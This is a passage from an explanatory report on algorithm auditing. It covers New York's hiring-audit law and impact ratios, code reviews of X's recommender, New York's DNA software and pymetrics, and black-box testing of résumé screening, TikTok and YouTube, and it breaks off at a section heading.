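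A low ratio was only the start of a legal argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group whether or not the employer meant it to. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the traditional steps. The worker shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. To win, the worker must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

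The four-fifths rule lost most of its federal backing in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability based on effects alone, and that practices such as aptitude tests should count as job-related by default. On 8 December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that this was a final rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC had projected in its agenda that the rule would take effect in January 2027.

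Title VII itself has not changed. In its regulatory plan, the EEOC (2026) says its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guidelines were an interpretation that courts could accept or reject. The EEOC also said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law still covers AI screening. Burrows has a stake in that view, having chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing civil rights law to these tools, but the text of the statute supports it.

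New York's formula doesn't depend on the guidelines, but its list of groups may depend on another rule that the EEOC dropped on the same day. The city defines its categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 to end that requirement. Without it, a company could argue that the city's definition no longer refers to any categories. That argument seems strained, since the intended categories are well known, but the city could prevent it by listing them in its own rules.

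Auditors can therefore no longer justify 0.8 by pointing to the EEOC. Those who use the number should give their own reason for it.

### Equal error rates, unequal selection

Even a precise impact ratio, computed at the right cut-off, may conflict with another reasonable idea of fairness, such as equal error rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 250 in group B are qualified. The tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so its error rates are the same for both groups. But it selects 400 of the 1,000 applicants from A and 200 of the 1,000 from B. The selection rates are therefore 40 and 20 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.5.

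This conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The group's selection rate is:

pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only when *t* = *f*, which means the tool is no more likely to pick a qualified applicant than an unqualified one. Even to reach a ratio of 0.8 with *t* at 80 per cent, the tool would have to select about 34 per cent of the unqualified applicants in each group.

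The employer could give up equal error rates instead. It could select 250 people from group A, which would mean rejecting half of that group's qualified applicants and a fifth of group B's. Or it could select 320 people from group B, of whom at least 70 would be unqualified.

The choice of criterion depends first on whether the record of who is qualified is reliable. Suppose the record comes from managers' ratings, and the managers overlook half of the qualified people in group B. Then 500 people in group B are actually qualified, and the tool misses 300 of them, or 60 per cent. An audit of error rates based on the same ratings would still report 20 per cent for both groups. The impact ratio doesn't use the ratings, so this fault can't distort it. This is the best reason to use it when the only evidence of merit is the opinion of people who may be biased.

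If the record is sound, the case for comparing error rates is stronger, but the reason for the gap in qualifications still matters. A surgeon needs a medical degree, but a warehouse worker may not need the degree that a hiring tool was trained to favor. If the employer drops that requirement, many of the "unqualified" applicants become qualified. Calculation also can't settle whether the burden of past disadvantage should fall on the applicants who suffered it, the applicants who didn't, or the employer. An auditor who reports only one of the two measures in effect makes that choice for the reader.

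The traditional steps in a Title VII case took account of both ideas, since the plaintiff first showed a disparity and the employer could then justify it by the needs of the job. A New York audit measures the disparity but doesn't examine whether the needs of the job justify it.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The search and its follow-up yielded 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other employers, such as restaurants or warehouses.

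These numbers don't establish that anyone broke the law. An employer that hasn't published an audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked better than what auditors described in interviews. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, research bodies in Britain and the United States, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts in late 2023. Drawing on these interviews, Wright and colleagues report that people in the audit industry said many, if not most, hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then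 declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained two low ratios.

The auditors' accounts are hearsay about unnamed clients, but employers have a clear incentive to withhold poor results. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, while publishing nothing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, at most $547,500 a year, and only if somebody complains. Wright and colleagues say they can't prove publication bias, but it still seems the most likely explanation.

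Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later collection, found that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. They counted audits, whereas the earlier study counted ratios, so the two results are closer than they look. If an audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 9-in-386 chance of being low, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of containing at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where the groups are smallest. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern, which is roughly what one would expect if some were due to chance.

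The formula did not make auditors consistent either. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Two auditors can calculate a criterion differently even when it does well on the reliability test for suitable criteria.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they lacked it for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect selection rates. If a tool selected *b* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between b/(n + x) and (b + x)/(n + x). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group; the lower assumes that none of them were selected, and the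 upper that all were. For group B in the first example, with 15 selections among 100 applicants, 50 unknown applicants would mean the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 43 per cent. The impact ratio could then be anything from 0.5 to 2.2, even before allowing for chance.

On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still far higher than the share of ratios published as below 0.8.

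Some audits contained no evidence about the tool. Sixteen per cent of the audit reports included test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Audits that use pooled records have a milder version of this problem, because readers usually can't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

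Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" without knowing the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had declared a failure.

### What the state's auditors found

The city agency responsible for the law relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

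*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the city found only one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 that the city had missed. Null compliance makes such breaches hard to confirm without the power to demand records. But so large a difference suggests that at least one of the two public bodies was not applying the law reliably, and the Comptroller's findings on the agency's reviews suggest it was the city.

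The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, would gain business from stricter enforcement. The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

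Illinois has taken a different approach from New York, which specifies a measurement but attaches no prohibition to it. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it, according to the National Law Review (2026). The prohibition is clear, but Illinois still faces the problem of how to measure discrimination.

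### Is a narrow metric worth having?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. It credits the law with one achievement, giving auditors a standard test. Some auditors also reported that the law had led companies to adopt wider safeguards they might otherwise have skipped.

A standard test makes an audit easier to check. Lam and colleagues, who perform these audits professionally, argue that a narrow scope and public criteria let people compare audits and judge how well auditors did them. The criticism of Local Law 144 is good evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues could detect impossible ratios, mismatched counts and random test data because the city had prescribed a formula and required the inputs. Nobody could check an auditor's opinion that a tool is "responsible" in this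 way. The ratio is also easy to calculate without access to the vendor's code, and the employer cannot define "qualified" in its own favour.

One argument against the impact ratio is that a tool that picks applicants at random would, in the long run, score 1.0 for every group, the best possible result, despite being useless. Burrows writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and the impact ratio doesn't measure this. It also doesn't separate the tool's behaviour from differences between applicants, which is why some researchers instead send language models résumés that differ only in a name. New York's version also omits age, disability and pregnancy. Job seekers can't compare a tool's ratio with that of an employer's human recruiters, who may be worse, because employers don't publish one for them.

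These objections are good reasons not to treat the ratio as a verdict on bias, but weaker reasons not to calculate it. Most of the technical faults are easy to fix by reporting the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, adding the interval and the missing-data limits, keeping the benchmark group fixed, excluding groups based on their number of people rather than their share of the data, and refusing test data that nobody can connect to real applicants.

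The missing threshold is harder to fix. Wright and colleagues favour a legal minimum for the ratio, even one that is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt", because employers now risk more by publishing a low ratio than by withholding it. But a strict minimum of 0.8 would ban the tool that made equal errors in both groups, and it would give companies a reason to look for data that raises their ratio above the minimum. It might be better to require an employer whose ratio fell below 0.8 to publish evidence that the tool predicts performance in the job and that it had looked for a less discriminatory alternative. This would bring the needs of the job back into the audit. Employers could still withhold unfavourable audits, so the city would also have to require every employer to file its audit before using the tool.

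## Code review: what it can and cannot establish

A low impact ratio doesn't show whether the cause is the tool's rules, its training data or the mix of applicants. Reading the code can sometimes distinguish these causes, but few outsiders get to do it. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) surveyed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), only one of these audits inspected source code directly, and it examined 59 open-source news apps. The survey covered only systems that anyone can use, such as search engines and social media, whose owners rarely publish their code. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how useful code review is.

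### What a reviewer reads

A code review can cover five kinds of material. In this invented example, auditors want to know whether a ranking tool penalises career gaps, and each kind of material leaves a question open that the next can answer.

| Material | What the auditors learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The tool can pass the length of career gaps to a scoring model | Whether it does so for this employer |
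| Configuration | The setting is on | What the model does with the information |
| Training code | The developers trained the model to imitate managers' past choices | What those choices were |
| Training data | The managers rarely hired people with gaps | How much of this the model picked up |
| Trained model | A two-year gap lowers an otherwise identical applicant's score by six points | How many of next year's female applicants will have gaps |

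Auditors can read the six points directly only if the model is simple. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results, so auditors can see the effect of a career gap in its weight. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it treats career gaps. Auditors have to run the model on chosen inputs, which is testing with better access.

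### Tracing X's timeline back to its sources

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommender system's code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, used this release to find out how much outsiders can learn from a platform's code.

The release has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about a year to read it once, and would still miss every setting that X stores elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead started from the finished timeline and worked backwards in five steps:

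1. List the components to inspect, based on X's public statements about what is live or new.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline, and follow its connections to each listed component.
3. Check reachability, which means keeping a component only if the code that serves the timeline can actually call it.
4. Trace each signal the component uses until its source turns up in the release or the trail leaves it.
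5. Classify the component by how much of it is open to inspection, and record everything missing as a "dead-end".

They used X's statements only to decide where to look, and checked every claim against the code. They could still have missed a component that X has never mentioned.

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
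| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | A multiplier that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow (0.75 by default) |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls an outside service, and which signals come back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

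A single decision can involve several classes. For example, when the system considers showing a paying subscriber's reply to a viewer who doesn't follow that person, a fixed rule discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old (class I). An external model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply (class III). The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results (class II). Two more multipliers, one for replies and one for accounts the viewer doesn't follow, then reduce the score to about 56 per cent of its value (0.75 × 0.75) if X uses the defaults.

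All 30 missing weights have a default of zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must use other values in practice. Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while post B has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as it did in documentation from 2023, B ranks higher, by 0.59 to 0.37. An auditor who had all the code but not the weights for likes and replies could not tell which post ranks higher.

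### Dead-ends and leftover code

The audit found 13 dead-ends, with three in class II, six in class III and four in class IV. They include both ranking models, the weights in use, the definitions of Grok's labels and the source of the evergreen table. For example, the researchers could establish that X's ranking model receives an author's paid-subscriber status as an input, but not whether this status raises the author's score. To fill this gap, they formulated a precise request for the scores of matched posts with the subscriber status switched on and off.

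The release contains 36 references to settings that no longer exist in it, but these apparent gaps are all in leftover code from 2023 that the current timeline never calls. One belongs to a rule that let subscribers' posts reach strangers without the usual like or follow from someone in the viewer's network. Anyone who found that rule by searching the repository could report it as current policy. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported such mechanisms themselves without the reachability check.

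The audit traces connections in the published code, which may differ from what X runs, and it can't show which settings are on or how often a rule applies. Elon Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the audited repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, which the audit doesn't cover. The audit is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can check in this kind of release, but much weaker evidence of what X's users see today.

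### Decisions inside a language model

The safety code X published in 2023 showed the design of its classifiers but not their weights. The 2025 code can attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, and four filters can remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. These features are off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned them on.

The filters are easy to read. If Grok labels a post as spam, the filter removes it. But the release does not define spam, "slop" or "low quality", so a reader cannot tell why a post received its label. Access to Grok's prompts and weights would not fully solve this, because the model may label the same post differently on a second run. Auditors would also need the original labels, which X stores.

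The code helped answer the sensitive question of whether a post's political label affects recommendations. One annotation marks a post as politically left, right or neutral, and a programmer commented beside it that this has no effect on recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer checked this by looking for any filter, multiplier or model input that used the label, and found none. That would be very hard to establish by watching outputs. They also found that the system can log how many posts of each leaning a viewer received, together with the viewer's ID. This logging is off by default, and it is unknown whether any unpublished service uses the logs.

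### A hidden function in New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. FST calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) ÷ Pr(E | Hd)

*E* is the DNA evidence. *Hp* is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and *Hd* is the defence's hypothesis that the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

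Leaving out one locus can therefore reverse the result. In a hypothetical case, 14 loci give a combined ratio of 20 and the fifteenth gives 0.04. The overall ratio is 0.8, which slightly favours the suspect. Without the fifteenth locus, it is 20, which the laboratory would describe as "moderate" support for the prosecution.

ProPublica reported that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases and successfully opposed defence requests to examine the code. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that a federal judge ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant evidence. Defence experts then found an undisclosed function. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the function dropped a locus whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to at least 97 per cent in any of four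 population groups. The laboratory had added the function after validating the software and had not told the state commission that approved FST.

Examining outputs alone would probably not have exposed this. FST did not report when it dropped a locus, and even for a DNA sample that scientists mixed themselves, there is no agreed correct likelihood ratio to compare with the software's answer.

But reading the code didn't show how much the function mattered. To find out, Matthews and colleagues ran FST with and without it on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24 per cent. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to any of them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. In five comparisons, FST produced a false match with the function but not without it.

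Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. Their table of results is more balanced, since five other false matches disappeared and the total was 23 with the function on or off. However, nine of the 23 gave at least "moderate" support to the prosecution with the function on, compared with five when it was off. The average effect was small, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on it, because a defendant in one of those comparisons could have faced seriously misleading evidence.

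### What the pymetrics auditors agreed not to question

The hiring company pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. In 2020, it paid Northeastern University for the outside audit that drew an open letter of protest, and the university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four Northeastern researchers wrote the report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without the company. Four pymetrics employees were co-authors of a separate academic paper, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

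The auditors mainly wanted to know whether the company's code tested each new model against the four-fifths rule as its documents described. They read the source code and eight notebooks, the working files in which data scientists build a model. Seven of the notebooks came from completed client projects.

Pymetrics' code implemented the rule correctly, and the models were not trained on race or sex. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding the system doctored data, but they failed. They found that the software did not stop an employee from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

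A model could pick up information about sex without receiving it as an input, which limits what the finding about inputs establishes. In the data the auditors received, between 30 and 47 per cent of the game measurements had different distributions for men and women, depending on the statistical test.

The audit's scope was also narrow. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use and whether the games predict job performance, which they felt unqualified to judge.

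That last omission now looks important. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the company's models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper also analysed each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.3 per cent of 883 positions.

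Both studies can be right. The code tested each model on people who had played the games in the past, and the people who later applied for a particular job may have been different. Wilson and colleagues had warned about this. Some of the models also date from before or after their audit, and some clients had customised tests, so the later results don't prove that the audit was wrong. But an employer who treated "passed" as a forecast for its own applicants would have been too confident.

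### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

A company could show auditors one version of its code and run another, by mistake or on purpose. The pymetrics auditors assumed good faith. They also sensibly watched an employee train, test and deploy a model, but the company still controlled what they saw.

British officials attempted a more demanding review of products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where its staff help government experts examine its products and their software. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. If the build is repeatable, the same source always produces the same binary, so reviewers can build their own copy and compare it with the file installed in the network.

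The centre's oversight board wanted this comparison to be routine, but in 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance", according to ITPro's *UK gov*. Skadden (2019) reports that a year later Huawei's build process was still so poorly controlled that the centre could not routinely confirm that it was testing the products in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress on matching binaries during 2020, ten years after the centre opened. It also found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering, which a binary match does not test.

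Online platforms pose a further difficulty, because their code runs on servers that outsiders can't inspect. Auditors could instead draw a random sample of past decisions from the platform's logs, run the recorded inputs through the reviewed code and compare the results. If 300 decisions all matched, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of decisions differed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A sample of that size would still miss a difference that affected one decision in 1,000 about three times in four. The method also requires genuine logs and a sample chosen by the auditors rather than the company.

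### Secrecy and cost

Auditors can read code that the public never sees. Companies object that their code is a trade secret and that publishing spam filters would help spammers, but these are mainly objections to publication. The second is clearly right for some components.

The pymetrics auditors worked inside a virtual computer the company provided, under a non-disclosure agreement. The lead auditor also promised not to work for a competitor, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's page of contracts and reports. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the team could discuss it publicly, but could not veto the findings. The drawbacks of this arrangement were that the company had the section on model training redacted and that the virtual computer lacked the memory for some of the larger tests.

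The judge in the FST case issued an order barring the parties from sharing or discussing the code. The order protected the laboratory but harmed people in other cases, who had no way to learn of the hidden function until she lifted it in 2017. A better arrangement would keep the code confidential but allow auditors to report faults to everyone affected.

AI is weakening the objection that code review takes too much work. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references through X's code, then checked each claim themselves. But AI can't recover a setting or a model that the company has withheld.

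### When a code review should count as evidence

Finding a fault takes less access than ruling one out. The experts in the FST case needed one harmful function and good reason to think that it had run in real cases. A favourable conclusion needs far more support, and a reader should look for the following:

1. The report gives the version, the dates and the components reviewed. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that YouTube recommends videos through its home page, search, autoplay and other features, each a separate product. "We reviewed the algorithm" could mean any of them.
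2. The auditors checked that the code they describe can affect the decisions in question. Otherwise they may be describing leftovers.
3. They had the settings in use during the audited period. Without these, they can say that a mechanism exists, but not that it is on or how strong it is.
4. If a trained model makes the decision, they could run the same version of it. If its answers vary, they also had the stored outputs.
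5. They matched the reviewed code to the running code by a repeatable build or a replay of logged decisions. A demonstration by the company is weaker evidence, and the report should state any remaining assumption of good faith.
6. They chose their own tests, and could publish an unfavourable result.
7. Any claim about the effect on people rests on measured outcomes for the people the system actually judges. For a hiring tool, this means results for each job.

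## Black-box testing: what outputs can and cannot show

Anyone who can use a system can test its outputs, even if its owner withholds the settings and models that a code review would need. Diakopoulos treats this access as the minimum for an audit. Auditors record what the system does with some inputs and draw conclusions about inputs they never tried. How far they can safely generalize depends mostly on how they chose the inputs.

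### Changing one attribute at a time

In a paired test, auditors might submit two job applications that differ only in the first name. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the name must have caused the difference. But the auditors still don't know whether the name affects the score through a written rule or through something a model learned from past hiring.

A language model may score the same text differently each time, so auditors should also submit some applications twice unchanged to measure this variation. If the scores of unchanged applications often differ by three points, a three-point gap between one application under the name Emily and its copy under the name James is very weak evidence that the name affected the score. Names suggest age and social class as well as sex and race, so auditors need many names for each group.

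Paired tests miss some kinds of disadvantage because they keep everything but the name the same. Suppose the invented ranking tool deducts six points for a two-year career gap. In a paired test, Emily and James have the same gap, so both lose six points and the tool passes. Among real applicants, more of the women may have gaps, and the impact ratio would reflect this. But the ratio can miss bias that a paired test would detect. A tool that marks down women's names could still have a ratio of 1.0 if the women who applied happened to be better qualified.

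### Why studies of résumé screening disagree

Researchers who used this design on language models have found bias in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on more than 500 résumés and tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into two lists of numbers and rank applicants by how similar the lists are. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of comparisons and women's names in 11.1 per cent. These figures count statistical comparisons rather than applicants, so they measure how consistently the bias appeared, not its size.

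In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked chat models to rate real applications for teaching jobs in an American school district. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers suspected that this came from developers' attempts to correct bias late in training, but they could not confirm it from outputs alone.

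Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removes the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to the request that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Despite the instruction not to discriminate, gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates then appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates.

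These results are compatible because the researchers tested different systems on different tasks. A vendor could use an embedding model to draw up a longlist and a chat model to rate the people on it, and the two biases would not cancel out for a Black applicant who never reached the longlist.

The models in all three studies are now old, so their numbers are a poor guide to how a tool on sale in late 2026 will behave. The finding about realistic prompts remains more useful, as a warning about audit methods. Auditors should test a hiring tool with the employer's actual prompt, because testing with a short, tidy one may give false assurance.

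### Scraping rankings

Some claims are precise enough for a script to check. Suppose a travel site states that it ranks flights by price. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, express this as a logical condition that no flight may appear above a cheaper one. The script submits routes and dates and compares the prices in each list. A single violation disproves the claim, and the evidence is easy to understand.

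If the site says only that it ranks by "relevance", there is no such condition to check. The auditors have to collect many rankings and fit their own model, called a surrogate, to predict them from price, duration, airline and other factors. Studying the surrogate may show that one airline's flights rank higher than their price and duration would suggest, but another surrogate might explain the same rankings equally well.

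Scraping lets auditors control the query, the time and the apparent location. However, it poorly reflects what a customer with an account and a long history sees, because the site may personalise that customer's results. A platform's official data interface can reflect this even less accurately. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that such interfaces are useful for studying what is on a platform, but not how its algorithm distributes it.

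### Simulated users

Mosnar and colleagues studied personalisation by running pairs of sock puppets on TikTok in January and February 2025. In the default set-up, each sock puppet watched 250 videos per session, for up to two minutes per video, over four sessions about a day apart. One of each pair was a control, and the other differed from it in a single respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked them.

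Even identical accounts receive different videos, so the researchers ran identical pairs to measure this noise. In a hypothetical example, identical accounts have 60 per cent of their videos in common, and accounts that differ only in their likes have 50 per cent in common. The difference in likes therefore explains 10 percentage points. Without the identical pair, an auditor might attribute the full 50-point gap between the other accounts to likes.

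The team was repeating a study by Boeker and Urman from more than three years earlier, which had found that following an account affected recommendations most. In the new results, watch time mattered most. When the team repeated some scenarios within a short period, it reached the same conclusions, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But changing only the evaluation metric could produce completely different findings, and so could small changes in the simulated users' interests.

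The researchers also used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on their own bots. The records suggested that, in some scenarios, TikTok might not have taken the bots' likes and follows into account. The follow button did not seem to work on the website even for accounts that weren't bots. So if an audit finds that following accounts has little effect, the platform may never have registered the follows. Few audits include this check, and it is worth copying. The whole replication took about nine person-months, which helps explain why few people attempt replications.

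### Donated histories and users' own tests

Real users can ask a platform for their records and give them to researchers. Diakopoulos considers such data more realistic than simulated use, and therefore stronger evidence, because the company has less room to dispute it. But auditors have less control over the conditions, so they can't tell what a donor would have watched without the recommendations. A viewing history also omits videos the platform offered and the donor ignored, and volunteers may differ from other users.

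Donated or purchased records also contain few of the people who matter most in a study of extremism. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which yielded only 144 histories of heavy far-right viewing, from 90 people.

Users sometimes organise tests themselves. Shen and colleagues describe how a person notices something odd and tells others, and the group then proposes explanations and tests them. Small business owners did this on Yelp because they suspected that its review filter penalised businesses that didn't advertise there. On Twitter, users who tested the image-cropping tool posted counter-evidence as well as further examples of bias.

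Such groups can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Paid crowdworkers are a weaker substitute because they may not resemble the system's users and they do tasks that somebody else designed.

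A user-led test can't show how often a system fails, because people post the failures they find striking. Five hundred badly cropped pictures could come from a total of a thousand or a hundred million. An auditor can use the examples to decide what to test, then measure the failure rate on a sample chosen in advance.

### Two answers about YouTube

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained more than 100,000 simulated users. Without logging in, each user watched 100 political videos from one of five ideological categories for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the videos on each user's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations from a fixed starting video. They concluded that YouTube directed users, especially those on the right, towards biased and increasingly radical content.

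Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2023 by giving their bots real people's viewing histories. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos as a real user, in the same order. One bot then continued with that person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top "up next" video or picking at random from the homepage. The researchers called these three "counterfactual bots" because they stood in for a version of the user who relied entirely on recommendations.

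The comparison is a subtraction:

estimated preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive result means the user's own viewing was more partisan than the recommendations. The average was positive for all three rules, and the gap was largest for heavy viewers of far-right videos. In the researchers' regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage and 0.029 for "up next", on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08.

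Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose that, on a scale where zero is politically neutral, a user's own viewing scores 0.20 and the recommended videos score 0.12. The recommendations are more partisan than a neutral feed but less partisan than what the user chooses. YouTube would fail an audit whose criterion is "the platform does not recommend partisan videos to partisan viewers", but pass one whose criterion is "the platform does not make viewing more partisan than it would otherwise be".

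But the baseline doesn't explain everything. Haroon and colleagues found that recommendations grew more radical along the trail, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no meaningful drift as their bots watched more videos. The two teams also used different training histories and different measures of partisanship, and only one used logged-in accounts. Nobody can tell from the two papers which of these differences mattered.

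Using real histories is a clear improvement, since few people watch 100 political videos in a row for half a minute each. But the real users chose their videos on a site full of recommendations, so their histories don't reflect only their preferences. A bot that picks at random from 15 homepage videos is also likely to pick extreme ones less often than a committed partisan, who could pick one every time. Recommendations could therefore be moderate on average and still steadily supply extreme videos to people who want them.

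Hosseinmardi and colleagues list further limits. They sped up the viewing, had no data from phones, and scored whole channels instead of individual videos. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, so their results can't show what it did before then. For the same reason, neither study is evidence about YouTube in late 2026.

### How many cases are enough

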